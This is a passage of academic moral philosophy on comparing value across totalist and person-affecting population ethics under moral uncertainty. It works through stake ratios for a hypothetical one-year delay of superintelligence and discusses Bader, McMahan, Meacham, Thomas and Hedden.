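MacAskill and colleagues use a debate about physical quantities to explain how two theories with the same rankings can differ. Comparativists think that the basic facts about mass are relations, such as one object being heavier than another. Absolutists think that each object has a mass of its own and that the relations follow from these masses. If a world were just like ours except that everything in it had twice the mass, an absolutist could say how it differed from ours. A comparativist seems unable to, because all the relations would be the same.

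The standard comparativist theory also assumes that for any two objects there is a third exactly as massive as the two together, which may be false if the universe is finite. The philosopher Brent Mundy avoided this assumption in 1987 by treating masses as abstract properties, which exist whether or not any object has them. MacAskill and colleagues adapt his account to choiceworthiness. On their account, each option has its own amount of choiceworthiness, and the amounts are larger if kinship utilitarianism is true than if Benthamite utilitarianism is. They note that this also makes sense of everyday remarks like "it's better than I thought it was", which compare the value something has with the value the speaker believed it had.

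Tarsney raised a problem for this account. Two people could have the same credences in the same theories, except that everything matters twice as much on all of the second person's theories. There are infinitely many such possibilities, so anyone's choice among them seems almost certain to be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues accept that these possibilities are real, and suggest that the amounts of value in the actual world help determine which amounts a person's beliefs are about. The problem does not affect decisions about a delay, because doubling the stakes on every theory leaves the stake ratio unchanged.

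If this account is right, there is a true answer to how much a present year matters on totalism and on presentism, but we have no instrument for finding it, as we have scales for weighing objects. MacAskill and colleagues call their answer to this problem "rather deflationary". They would choose among the amplified versions of a theory the way philosophers choose among moral theories, by intuitions about cases and more general arguments.

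Which version of impartial utilitarianism Sophie should favour depends on why she changed her mind. If its simplicity attracted her, she should probably give most credence to the Benthamite view. If it seemed arbitrary to her which people she was related to, she should favour the kinship view. They think either would make more sense than a view on which strangers matter a million times more than she used to believe.

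A presentist who starts to take totalism seriously is in a similar position. She might find it arbitrary that a baby counts if born the day before a decision but not if born the day after. She would then extend her concern for living people to future people, and a present year would keep its value. Or she might conclude that welfare matters only because it makes the world better, and that she was wrong to think living people's welfare had any further importance. A present year would then be worth less on totalism than on presentism. If she had seen two equally strong reasons to extend a life and kept only one of them under totalism, a present year would be worth twice as much on presentism as on totalism, and the stake ratio for the one-year delay would fall from 92 to 46.

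### Good for someone or good for the world

Greaves and Ord claim that totalism and presentism differ only over which people's welfare counts. This claim fits the first way of becoming a totalist.

Bader's *Person-affecting utilitarianism* gives a reason to doubt it. Bader points out that the totalist formula adds up the value of people's welfare without specifying whether that value is personal good, which is how good a life is for the person living it, or impersonal good, which is how much better the life makes the world. Totalism in its usual form concerns impersonal good, while a person-affecting view, as Bader understands it, concerns only personal good.

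A totalist can agree that an extra year is good for Ada. But Bader objects that on the impersonal version of totalism, the benefit to Ada matters only because it goes along with an improvement to the world. He compares this to appreciating a beautiful painting for its price. If more beautiful paintings always cost more, a buyer who cares only about price would pick the same paintings as an art lover but value them for the wrong reason. Similarly, an impersonal totalist and a presentist could agree in every choice that affects only Ada but value her year for different reasons.

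Bader adds that different kinds of good have different units. Even if one unit of personal good always came with one unit of impersonal good, the two wouldn't be interchangeable, just as a one-to-one exchange rate doesn't let travellers spend their own currency abroad. We would know how much impersonal good accompanies a benefit to a person, but not how to weigh the two kinds of good against each other.

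Totalism could rest on personal good instead if existing can be better for a person than never existing. Creating Cora would then benefit her, much as extending Ada's life benefits Ada, and Greaves and Ord would be right that only the bearers differ. Bader rejects this because comparing how well Cora fares in two outcomes requires her to have a life in both, and she has none in an outcome where she never exists. He thinks the only defensible utilitarianism based on personal good compares populations of the same size and leaves populations of different sizes incomparable. That theory, which is not presentism, would not rank extinction against survival if the two differed in how many people ever lived.

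But a totalist may not need the comparison that Bader rejects. She could hold that Cora's existence makes the world better because Cora's life is good for her, without claiming that it is better for her than never existing. Bader replies that the world would then be better without being better for anyone, which separates the goodness of the world from what is good for people. He also argues that the goodness of an option can favour it only over alternatives that have some value too, and never existing has no value for Cora. These are serious objections, though a totalist will deny that every improvement must be an improvement for someone.

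Greaves and Ord's claim therefore seems true of some versions of totalism and false of others. We cannot tell from the rankings which version we are dealing with, because all the versions rank outcomes alike. Even a difference in reasons does not show a difference in weight, because two people can value something equally for different reasons.

Suppose someone gives half her credence in totalism to the version that values present people for the same reason as presentism does, and half to the impersonal version, which the universal scale makes comparable too. If a present year were worth only a tenth as much on the impersonal version as on presentism, the average over the two versions would be 0.55 and the stake ratio about 50. The ratio cannot fall below 46, however little a year is worth on the impersonal version. At 3% credence in totalism, a ratio above 32 is enough, so she should favour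 the delay.

### If both kinds of good count

A theory that includes both kinds of good could help us compare the theories that include only one. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, artistic and scientific accomplishment, or both have value. He is certain how to trade them off if both have value. They think he can reasonably use that trade-off to compare the theory on which only pleasure matters with the theory on which only accomplishment does.

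To do the same for population ethics, we can suppose that personal and impersonal good both matter. An extra year for Ada is then good in two ways, while a year in the life of someone we create is good in only one, as long as creating people does not benefit them. Suppose a person judges that, if both kinds of good counted, one more year for Ada would be worth three years of new people's lives. One of those three years matches the impersonal good of Ada's year, so the personal good is worth the other two. A present year is therefore worth twice as much on the person-affecting view as on totalism. For the factor to be 92, the person would have to judge that Ada's year was worth 93 years of new people's lives.

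Bader opposes this kind of theory. He thinks it counts existing people's welfare twice, which biases it against people who might be created. He also denies that the two kinds of good can be weighed against each other, because they have no common unit. Someone who agrees with him about this resembles Beth, another character in *Moral Uncertainty*, who is certain that if pleasure and accomplishment both have value, they cannot be weighed against each other. MacAskill and colleagues find it reasonable for her to think that the theories about pleasure and accomplishment are also incomparable with each other. On Bader's account of the two goods, then, impersonal totalism and a person-affecting view would have no stake ratio.

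### How large a factor the escape needs

Let k be the value of a present year on the person-affecting view, divided by its value on totalism. The agreement premise sets k at 1. The table shows how large k must be before someone should oppose the one-year delay, for three sizes of future. The first is the original example's million years on Earth, and the second is a thousand times as long.

| Credence in totalism | A million years on Earth | A billion years on Earth | A century of the settled supercluster |
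|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9 | 1,890 | 2.7 billion |
| 10% | 10 | 10,300 | 15 billion |
| 50% | 92 | 92,600 | 130 billion |

A factor of 1.9 is easy to believe. If a person-affecting view gives a second reason to extend Ada's life, as strong as the totalist one, the factor is 2. So for someone with 2% credence in totalism, the result for the smallest future in the table is very sensitive to why welfare matters.

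The factors in the bottom row are much harder to accept. At a factor of 92, giving Ada one more year matters about as much on the person-affecting view as saving a newborn's whole life does on totalism. At 92,600, it matters as much as saving more than 900 newborns.

Other moral considerations can provide a rough check. Suppose someone thinks that keeping promises matters equally on both views, and that if totalism is true, it would be barely acceptable to break a certain promise to give a stranger one more day of life. The person-affecting view would then permit breaking the same promise for an extra 16 minutes of life with a factor of 92, and for less than a second with a factor of 92,600. She could avoid these conclusions by saying promises matter more on the person-affecting view too, but then she is amplifying her whole morality and needs a reason for that.

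One possible reason is that the total value in the world should be the same on both views. If later generations don't count, the welfare of present people would have to be worth more to make up for them. In the example, if the launch succeeds, present people have 11.2 trillion life-years ahead of them and later people have 7,000 trillion, so k would have to be 626. The stake ratio would fall to about 0.15.

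MacAskill and colleagues describe a case that counts against this kind of compensation. Meursault reads nihilist books and loses his moral beliefs one by one. He decides that art has no value, then that other people's interests give him no reasons to act, and finally that even his own happiness doesn't matter. It seems natural to say that he finds less and less value in the world. If the total value he saw had to stay the same, his own happiness would become more and more important to him until the last step, when it would be worth nothing. A totalist who stops believing that future lives matter likewise finds less value in the world, and it would be strange if this showed that living people mattered 626 times as much as she had thought.

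The factor someone needs also grows with the size of the future, but her reasons for giving present people extra weight don't depend on how many people might live later. If the benefit to Ada supports a factor of 5, it does so whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion.

Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to have very low credence in "hysterical" theories, on which everything matters a million times more than on the natural version. To keep such theories from greatly affecting expected moral value, the credence would have to be extremely low. If someone gave the hysterical version even a 1 in 1,000 chance, conditional on the person-affecting view, the average factor would be about 1,000. Keeping the average below 2 would require a chance of less than about 1 in a million. The same applies to hysterical versions of totalism, which would push the result the other way.

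### The two-envelopes problem

Being unsure about the factor k causes a further problem. Suppose someone thinks k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. If she measures everything in totalist units, a present year on the person-affecting view is worth 0.1 or 10 units, which is 5.05 on average, and the stake ratio falls from 92 to about 18. But she could equally measure everything in person-affecting units. A year on totalism is then worth 10 or 0.1 units, again 5.05 on average, and the stake ratio rises to about 460. With 2% credence in totalism, she should oppose the delay on the first calculation and favour it on the second.

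This resembles the two-envelope puzzle. You pick one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or half of x, which is 1.25x on average, so you should apparently switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back. The mistake is to treat x as the same amount in both cases. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, x is £10 when switching would double your money and £20 when switching would halve it. You are equally likely to gain or lose £10, so you have no reason to switch.

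Brian Tomasik's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering, describes the moral version of the problem. Suppose we can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and an elephant's pain matters either as much as a human's or a quarter as much. If helping the human counts as 1, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or ½, an average of 1.25. If helping the two elephants counts as 1 instead, helping the human is worth either ½ or 2, which also averages 1.25, so each choice looks better when we use the other as the unit.

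Tomasik gives another example that is closer to population ethics. Jim has a mostly happy life and dies of cancer at 23 after months of severe pain. On traditional utilitarianism, his happiness outweighs his suffering by ten to one. On a form of negative utilitarianism, which gives suffering extra weight, his suffering outweighs his happiness by ten to one. If we give happiness the same value on both theories, Jim's life is worth 10 − 1 = 9 on the first and 10 − 100 = −90 on the second. With equal credence in each theory, his life was bad in expectation. If we instead give suffering the same value on both, his life is worth 10 − 1 = 9 on the first and 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 on the second, so it was good in expectation.

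Tomasik argues that the problem has a solution when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose we know which brain activity we value, and doubt only how much of it elephants have. One human has 1 unit, and two elephants together have either half a unit or 2 units. The elephants' average is 1.25 units, so we should help the elephants rather than the human. Switching to another unit would not change this, provided we kept track of its size in each case. When two moral theories disagree about what matters, he thinks there is no such quantity to measure, because each theory's unit is arbitrary.

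His alternative in the Reducing Suffering essay is a moral parliament whose factions bargain and divide resources. This works well for a budget, but a decision about whether to delay superintelligence for a year is harder to divide. A presentist majority might still fund more safety research in exchange for an earlier launch. How much the totalists could get would depend on the bargaining rules.

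The universal scale would provide the missing quantity and do the work that pounds do in the envelope puzzle. On that account, asking how likely k is to be 10 leaves something out. We also need to know whether k would be 10 because a present year matters a great deal on the person-affecting view or because it matters very little on totalism. The stake ratio for the delay is then

R = 92 × (average value of a year on totalism) / (average value of a year on the person-affecting view),

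where each average covers the versions of that theory, weighted by their credence given that the theory is true. The table shows three sets of beliefs, all of which give equal credence to factors of 10 and 0.1.

| Belief about the units | Person-affecting and totalist values if k is 10 | Person-affecting and totalist values if k is 0.1 | Stake ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalist value known | 10 and 1 | 0.1 and 1 | 18 |
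| Person-affecting value known | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 10 | 460 |
| Neither known | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 92 |

In the last row, a year is worth 5.5 on average on both theories, so the ratio is the same as under the agreement premise. Someone who is equally unsure about both theories, and has no reason to expect larger values on either, could therefore use the ratio of 92 without believing that k is exactly 1. Her averages also have to be finite, which they may not be if she takes hysterical theories too seriously.

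### Taking our own experience as the unit

For animals, one proposed solution is to hold the value of human welfare fixed. We know how bad our own pain is because we feel it, and learning more about the brain does not change how bad it feels. When we wonder how much a chicken's pain matters, we are asking how far the chicken has something like what we already care about. That makes the uncertainty factual, and Tomasik agrees that factual uncertainty can be averaged in a single unit.

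This might seem to support using present people's welfare as the unit for both totalism and person-affecting views. Ada's pain feels the same to her whichever view is true. Suppose the two views are competing explanations of why that pain is bad, and her sense of how much it matters comes before either explanation. Then she can hold its importance constant and ask only which other people's pain matters in the same way. A view on which her pain mattered 92 times as much would be a poor explanation of what she already knew.

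However, the uncertainty about future people is different, because nobody doubts that they would feel pain and happiness much as we do. We are unsure whether the happiness of people who need never exist gives us a reason to create them, and no discovery about their experience would settle that. The two views may also be about different kinds of value, if welfare matters on one because it makes the world better and on the other because it is good for someone. Someone torn between the views could know how Ada's pain feels without knowing how much it matters on each. She would still get a ratio of 18 if she held the totalist value fixed and 460 if she held the person-affecting value fixed.

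## A person who dies during the delay: do the views see the same loss?

Rosa is a hypothetical 75-year-old who dies during the one-year delay. On Bostrom's assumptions, new medicine would have given her another 1,400 years of life if the launch had gone ahead at once and succeeded. Totalism and a person-affecting view could give a year of Rosa's life the same value and still differ on how bad her death is overall. For instance, a theory might also count how her death affects other people, or give her distant years less weight than her next few.

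The agreement premise concerns only the value of a year, so a disagreement about her death does not by itself refute it. But the disagreement can change the stake ratio, and some person-affecting theories may not give any amount to compare. Philosophers proposed these theories without applying them to a delay of superintelligence. The figures below extend the earlier worked example and are only illustrations.

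### If someone else lives in her place

Suppose the world can support only a fixed number of people. If Rosa dies, there is room for a new person, who also lives for 1,400 years. On totalism, the new person's life makes up for the years that Rosa loses, so her death leaves the total unchanged. On presentism, the new person does not count, so the loss is still 1,400 years.

The two theories now differ completely on Rosa's death, but a year of her life still has the same value under both. If we could save her without preventing the other person's birth, the full 1,400 years would be a gain under totalism.

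Replacing the people who die during the delay has little effect on the stake ratio. If new people replaced all 62 million, the totalist gain would rise from 6,924 billion life-years to 7,011 billion and the person-affecting loss would stay at about 76 billion, so the ratio would rise from 92 to 93. Replacement matters more when the delay does little to prevent extinction. If no one is replaced, a totalist opposes a delay that lowers the risk of extinction by less than 1 in 81,000, but with full replacement she favours any delay that lowers it at all.

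Many people would object that a new person cannot make up for Rosa. McMahan's distinction between comparative and noncomparative benefits, from *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, can express this objection. A benefit is comparative if going without it would be worse for the person. Extending Rosa's life is a comparative benefit, while creating someone with a good life is a noncomparative one, because nobody is worse off if we don't create them. McMahan assumes we have reason to provide both kinds of benefit, but more reason to provide comparative ones.

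In one of McMahan's examples, we can either save Alex, who is 30 and would live to 70, or create Ben, who would live to 80. We should save Alex, which McMahan calls the common-sense view, if comparative benefits count more than twice as much as noncomparative ones. By the same weighting, Rosa's replacement would make up for less than half of what she loses.

A view like this is neither totalist nor person-affecting in the sense used here, since creating happy people adds some value. Someone who accepted it would not need a second theory to judge the delay. If a year of a new person's life counted for more than about 1.1% of a year of Rosa's, the 7,000 billion later life-years would outweigh the 76 billion that present people lose. Someone who valued existing people fifty times as much as new ones would therefore still favour the delay.

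### People who exist on both options

Rosa is already alive, so her loss counts in full under necessitarianism. Most later people are left out because the delay changes who is conceived. Even if every conception stayed the same, necessitarianism could still give no weight to the generations that the delay might save.

When we are unsure what each option will lead to, we need to say who exists "on both options". Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, defines the necessary people separately for each state of the world, as those who would exist in that state whichever option we chose. Suppose that in the actual state, launching now would kill everyone and launching next year would not. People born after next year's launch would then exist only if we delayed, so they are not necessary people in that state. If we apply necessitarianism this way, its stake in the delay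 stays close to 76 billion life-years and the ratio close to 92.

Harm-minimising views start from what each person could have had. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, defines a person's peak as the highest lifetime welfare she has on any available option. An option harms her by the amount her welfare falls below this peak. On this view, we should choose the option with the least total harm to the people who exist in it.

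If Rosa's peak is M and her welfare is w, the delay harms her more than an immediate launch by

(M − w(delay)) − (M − w(launch)) = w(launch) − w(delay).

The peak cancels when we subtract one harm from the other, so the difference in harm equals the difference in welfare. With one unit for each year of life, Rosa has 75 units if we delay and 1,475 if we launch successfully. The delay harms her by 1,400 and the launch does not harm her. Suppose we add a third option that would give her 2,475 units. The harm from delay rises to 2,400 and the harm from launch to 1,000, but the difference is still 1,400. The same holds for everyone who exists on every option, so for them, comparing harms instead of welfare still matches totalism.

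Meacham's treatment of people who are not yet alive makes a larger difference. He starts from Derek Parfit's case of a 14-year-old girl who can have a child now or wait until she is 21. A child born now would have a hard life that is still worth living. If she waits, she will have a different child with a much better life. Having the child now seems wrong, but it isn't worse for that child, who would otherwise never exist.

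Meacham solves this by treating the two children as counterparts, as if they were one child who could have had either life. In general, he pairs as many people as possible between the available outcomes. Anyone who exists before the choice is their own counterpart, so Rosa is paired with Rosa.

Meacham's view pairs people across the two options, so it counts many of the future people whom necessitarianism leaves out. Suppose that humanity survives on either option and that the delay makes later lives slightly better. This improvement hardly counts on necessitarianism, because the two options contain different people, but Meacham's view counts it in full for each pair. With 70 trillion later people, an improvement worth about nine and a half hours of life to each would then outweigh the net loss to present people.

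The same reasoning does not count the generations lost in an extinction. After an extinction, nobody exists to fall below a peak, and if humanity survives, happy future people do not fall below theirs. So if we know what each option will lead to, failing to create a happy generation harms nobody.

However, Meacham mostly sets uncertainty aside. He suggests that we might measure harm by expected welfare, but Thomas warns that this could turn the harm-minimising view back into something like totalism if non-existence counts as zero welfare. A future person whose chance of existing fell by 0.1 percentage points would then lose some expected welfare, and these losses, added up over 70 trillion such people, would make up most of the totalist stake. The harm-minimising view would therefore favour the delay as well.

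### Reasons that depend on a person's existence

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and rejects the assumption that we should promote well-being. Similarly, someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make extra promises just so that more promises are kept.

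Rosa exists, so we have a reason to give her the 1,400 years. To weigh this reason against what is at stake under totalism, we also need to know how strong it is, and conditionality alone doesn't settle that. We would need an account of how such reasons trade off, for example whether a guaranteed 700 years for Rosa is as good as an even chance of 1,400.

If the strength of our reason to help someone is proportional to the size of the benefit, Frick's view and totalism agree on the relative value of any benefits to present people. We could then give a year of Rosa's life the same value on both. If Frick's view implies only that we have a reason to help her, and not how strong that reason is, we have no quantity to match with totalism's and can't include the view in a calculation of expected moral value.

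Even if Rosa's lost years can be quantified, the two views may value them on different grounds. Frick contrasts state-regarding reasons with bearer-regarding reasons, which concern the person whose welfare is at stake. This contrast is close to Bader's division between impersonal and personal good, and it raises the same doubt about whether the two views' units match.

*Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick treats two different distinctions as one. He first introduces state-regarding reasons as reasons to bring valuable things into existence. A totalist believes in such reasons, but she can still want Rosa to live for Rosa's own sake. If so, the contrast does not show that a year of Rosa's life matters either more or less on Frick's view than on the totalist's.

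### Claims that do not add up

Other views reject adding different people's losses together. Steuwer argues in *One by One* that because people are separate from one another, we must consider each person's point of view separately. A simple theory in this spirit, which may not be Steuwer's own, is that we should compare people's claims one at a time and choose the option that satisfies the strongest.

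Suppose we know that Rosa will die if we delay. Her claim against the delay is then worth 1,400 years. Each person who would survive the year has a claim in favour of the delay worth 1.4 expected years, because it lowers their risk of dying in an extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Rosa's claim is a thousand times stronger, and it prevails however many people have the weaker one. Even if the delay lowered the risk by ten points, each survivor would gain only 140 expected years. Under this theory, we would therefore reject a delay that totalism and presentism both support.

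The result depends on knowing who will die. If everyone faced the same risk, each person would have about a 0.78% chance of dying during the delay, an expected loss of about 11 years. Everyone would then favour a delay that lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points, the same threshold as on presentism. But people of Rosa's age face a much higher risk than most, so they have stronger claims against waiting.

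This theory can give Rosa's loss the same value as totalism does. On both, 1,400 more years for her could be worth twice as much as 700, and we could set the value of one year equal. But the strongest claim against the delay is only about 1,400 life-years, because the other deaths do not add to it. If we treated that as the theory's whole stake, the stake ratio would be about 5 billion, and almost any credence in totalism would be enough to favor the delay.

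Someone who holds the theory could fairly object that this scale makes her view look trivial. She may think it extremely important not to let Rosa die, though not as a result of adding up people's losses. We could instead set the two theories equal on the importance of preventing all 62 million deaths. The ratio would then be about 80, but a single year for Rosa would no longer be worth the same on both theories. Agreement about the value of one person's years fixes the scale only if the theories also combine people's losses in the same way.

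### Interests that fade with time

The theories above that assign a size to Rosa's loss count all 1,400 of her lost years equally. McMahan gives a reason to count the distant years for less in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. He argues against the life-comparative account of death, on which how bad a death is depends on how much good life it takes away. If that were right, the worst time to die would be immediately after beginning to exist. The death of a fetus would be a much greater misfortune for the fetus than a young adult's death is for the young adult, which McMahan finds deeply implausible.

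On his own account, the strength of a person's interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be when it comes and how closely she is now related to herself at that later time. Memories, desires, character traits and her brain's continuing capacity for consciousness can all connect her to her later self. A fetus has few or none of these connections to its later life, so it has at most a weak interest in surviving. An adult has many, but they normally weaken with time.

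McMahan builds on a thought experiment of Parfit's. A surgeon moves one half of a dying man's brain into each of his two brothers, whose own cerebral hemispheres have been destroyed. Two people wake up, each with a similar connection to the original man. He cannot be identical to both of them, but Parfit thinks he has kept most of what matters in survival. If Parfit is right, we have reason to care about our own future because of this kind of connection, which, unlike identity, comes in degrees.

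Rosa may be closely connected to herself at 76 and only slightly to herself at 800. Suppose her present interest in a year fades by 1% for each year that she would have to wait for it. If we add this rate to her yearly risk of death after the launch, which is 1/1,400, and divide 1 by the total, we get the number of years that she loses, weighted by her interest in them:

1 / (0.01 + 1/1,400) ≈ 93.

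Without the fading, the same formula gives 1,400. The following table applies it to the delay's 54 million net deaths and leaves the totalist gain unchanged.

| Yearly fading of interest | Weighted years lost per death | Stake ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 92 |
| 0.1% | 583 | 220 |
| 1% | 93 | 1,374 |
| 5% | 20 | 6,500 |

With 1% fading, totalism needs only about 0.07% of the combined credence to prevail. The limit of 0.78 percentage points, above which both views favour the delay, stays the same because extinction would also take mostly distant years from present people, so their loss shrinks in the same proportion.

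In the table, we assume that Rosa's next year is worth the same on both views. This is a natural way to match them because her interest in that year is almost at full strength. We could instead treat her whole death as equally bad on both views, which would return the ratio to 92, but a year in the near future would then have to be worth 15 times as much on the person-affecting view as on totalism. The views can agree on how much good a year at age 800 would do Rosa once she reached it, but they disagree about how much she has at stake in it when she is 75.

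Someone might object that if Rosa reached 800, she would then have a strong interest in staying alive. McMahan faces a similar objection about injuries before birth. A fetus has little present interest in its later life, yet injuring it can clearly be wrong. One explanation is that the injury frustrates strong interests the person will have later, whereas death prevents those interests from arising. On this reasoning, Rosa's death frustrates only the interest she has at 75.

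A totalist would reply that Rosa's good years are lost in either case. McMahan himself now thinks the explanation fails for many injuries, because a serious injury can change a life so much that the person would have had quite different interests without it. He also believes there are impersonal reasons to produce well-being, so even on his view the strength of Rosa's interest need not be the only reason to save her.

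### When future misery counts and future happiness does not

Fading interests strengthen the totalist side by shrinking what present people have at stake. Another common belief, the procreation asymmetry, works against the totalist side by adding later people to the person-affecting side, but only those who will be miserable. It holds that we ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives, but need not create people who would certainly have good ones. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, note that this belief is popular among non-utilitarian philosophers but surprisingly hard to defend with a theory, and they consider Frick's defence more plausible than earlier ones.

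Meacham's harm-minimising view includes the asymmetry because he treats non-existence as zero welfare when he works out a person's peak. A new person with a welfare of −5 falls 5 units below a peak of 0, which counts as harm. A new person with a welfare of 5 is at her peak, so her welfare counts neither for nor against creating her.

We can build the same idea into presentism by adding the welfare of later people whose lives are bad:

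V(X) = present people's welfare + the (negative) welfare of later people with bad lives.

Suppose that 5% of later life-years belong to people whose lives are bad, and that a year of a bad life is as bad as a year of a good life is good. The delay saves 7,000 billion later life-years in expectation, of which 350 billion are bad and 6,650 billion are good.

| Effect of the delay, in billions of life-years | Totalism | Asymmetric view |
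|---|---|---|
| Present people, net | −75.6 | −75.6 |
| Good later years, in expectation | +6,650 | 0 |
| Bad later years, in expectation | −350 | −350 |
| Total | +6,224.4 | −425.6 |

The stake ratio falls from 92 to about 15, mainly because the person-affecting loss is more than five times as large as before. The totalist gain is also about a tenth smaller.

A larger future does not restore the old ratio. Let F be the number of later life-years that the delay saves in expectation, in billions, and let b be the share of them that are bad. The stake ratio is

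R = ((1 − 2b)F − 75.6) / (bF + 75.6).

As F grows, the 75.6 billion that present people lose has less effect on the ratio, which approaches (1 − 2b)/b from below. If b is 5%, that limit is 0.9/0.05 = 18, so the ratio stays below 18 even if humanity settles the whole supercluster.

| Share of later life-years that are bad | Stake ratio in the example | Upper limit for any size of future | Credence in totalism needed at the limit |
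|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84 | 998 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 47 | 98 | 1% |
| 5% | 15 | 18 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 7 | 8 | 11% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3 | 25% |

The last column is b/(1 − b) because bad years count against the delay under both theories, while good years count in its favour only under totalism. If c is someone's credence in totalism, a very large future has an expected moral value of about c(1 − b) − b per life-year, which is positive only if c is greater than b/(1 − b). Someone with 2% credence in totalism would oppose the delay if more than about 2% of later life-years were bad, no matter how many later life-years there were.

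The intensity of suffering matters as much as its frequency. If bad years still made up 5% of the total, but each was ten times as bad as a good year is good, totalism would need about 53% of the combined credence in a very large future. A totalist would still think that future worth having, because the good years would outweigh the bad by almost two to one.

Greaves and Ord's limit result doesn't apply to the asymmetric view, because the view's case against the delay, bF + 75.6, grows without bound as the future gets larger. The view does this with a value function that ranks all outcomes and gives exact differences between them, though Greaves and Ord doubted that any serious theory would behave like this.

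The agreement premise is true throughout this example. Rosa's 1,400 years count as 1,400 on both theories, and every other living person's years also count the same on both. The argument fails later, in the step from the common scale to the claim that far more is at stake on totalism.

### Can good lives make up for bad ones?

The asymmetric view has the disturbing implication, though, that it would be better for everyone to die now, even counting the loss to Rosa and all the others. In the example, extinction would take 11,200 billion life-years from the people now alive, but a future of 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years, 5% of them bad, would contain 350,000 billion bad ones. On this view, the delay is bad mostly because it makes humanity more likely to survive.

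Meacham considers a version of this objection, raised by Richard Sikora and Nils Holtug, in which people stop having children to avoid creating a few miserable ones. He replies that the case brings in other intuitions, such as a right to have children or the value of the species. He also points out that deciding not to have a child can affect later people in unpredictable ways too, so it may not reduce harm. This second reply seems right for one couple's decision, but it helps less with extinction, which leaves no later people to be harmed.

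In an online comment, Meacham discusses a case in which the problem arises even though every possible life is worth living. One future contains three people with welfare 1, 2 and 3, another contains three people with welfare 2 each, and a third is empty. In each populated future, someone is one unit worse off than they or their counterpart would be in the other. The empty future harms nobody, so the view requires choosing it.

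Thomas rejects harm minimisation partly because it favours extinction. He connects this with a choice about whether to create one person, Eve, whose welfare would depend on a coin toss. Her welfare would be 100 if the coin landed on either side and −1 if it landed on its edge, which is extremely unlikely. If we minimise expected harm, we must not create her. Since any child might have a bad life, this would be a reason never to have children. Thomas finds it more plausible that creating Eve is allowed because her life would be good in expectation.

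He then argues that we should judge a risk to one person the same way as a mix of good and bad lives across several people. Suppose we could create three people, knowing that two will have good lives and one a slightly bad life, but not knowing which one. Each of them faces a gamble like Eve's, with different odds. If it is fine to create Eve because her prospects are good on balance, it should also be fine to create the group because its lives are good on average. Someone who accepts this cannot count the bad lives and ignore the good ones.

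Thomas develops four theories on which good new lives can offset bad ones without making it obligatory to create anyone. On the two "soft" theories, but not the two "hard" ones, good new lives can also make up for costs to existing people like Rosa. (The other difference is whether it matters if a better-off future person is the same person.) When the same people exist on every option, all four theories agree with totalism, so they give Rosa's 1,400 years their full value.

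If later lives are equally good on average with and without the delay, Thomas's theories give the following results for the example with 5% bad years.

| Theory | Strength of the case against the delay, in billions of life-years | Stake ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Harm minimisation, using expected harm | 425.6 | 15 |
| Thomas's hard theories | 75.6 | 82 |
| Thomas's soft theories | 0 | no conflict |

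On the hard theories, the 6,650 billion good years cancel the 350 billion bad ones but do not offset the losses of the people who die during the delay. The ratio is slightly below 92 only because the bad years reduce the totalist gain. It has no upper limit, because the case against the delay stays at 75.6 billion as the future grows. On the soft theories, the good years cancel both the bad years and the losses of those who die, so delaying and launching are both permissible.

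These strengths come from comparing two options at a time. With three or more options, Thomas's theories can require choosing B over A, C over B and A over C, and he uses a method from voting theory to choose among them. The figures in the table are therefore most reliable for a choice between launching now and waiting a year.

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer holds that the suffering in a new life can require us not to create it, while the happiness can only permit us to create it. A single number would summarize this view poorly, because happiness could make the delay permissible without making it better than launching. Pummer also counts suffering within lives that are good overall, so if we counted only suffering and ignored the reasons that permit creating lives, the case against a larger future would be stronger than in the example with 5% bad lives.

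Even the strictest asymmetric view could favour the delay if waiting made the future better. Thomas compares three options: leaving things as they are, removing a small risk of extinction, and removing an equally small risk of a drab future that contains many bad lives. Removing either risk requires some sacrifice from present people. On reasonable assumptions, all four of his theories rule out leaving things as they are, in large part because of the bad lives in the drab future.

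A very small improvement in later years is enough to justify the delay on the asymmetric view. Suppose an extra year of safety research lowered the share of bad later years from 5% to 4.99%. That would remove about 700 billion bad life-years, more than the 425.6 billion that the view counts against the delay. Someone who accepted the view would then favour waiting, even though Rosa's loss and humanity's greater chance of survival both count against it. If the delay instead raised the share of bad years by the same amount, that person would oppose it more strongly.

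## Hedden's population case: does swamping refute the scale?

Some people reject the shared scale because of its results, whatever the reasons for adopting it. Someone maximizing expected moral value on this scale may have to act on a theory she is almost certain is false. They argue that a scale with this result must be wrong.

Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, gives a well-known example. (MITE stands for "maximize intertheoretic expectation", his name for following expected moral value.) A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but halve average happiness from x to x/2. On totalism, the policy makes the world better by

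24 billion × x/2 − 6 billion × x = 6 billion × x.

On the average view, or averagism, the policy makes the world worse by only x/2. The stake ratio is 12 billion, so a person should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in averagism. Hedden writes that "this seems crazy".

Much of the craziness comes from the choice of unit. The calculation in effect gives the two theories equal values in a world with one inhabitant. Suppose we multiply every averagist value by k, and the policy would raise the population to N. Totalism favours the policy by N × x/2 − 6 billion × x, and averagism opposes it by k × x/2. With equal credence in the two theories, totalism prevails when N is more than 12 billion + k.

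| Multiplier k | Population above which totalism prevails, at equal credence | Confidence in averagism needed to refuse an increase to 24 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 billion | 99.9999999916% |
| 6 billion | 18 billion | 67% |
| 12 billion | 24 billion | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 1,012 billion | 1.2% |

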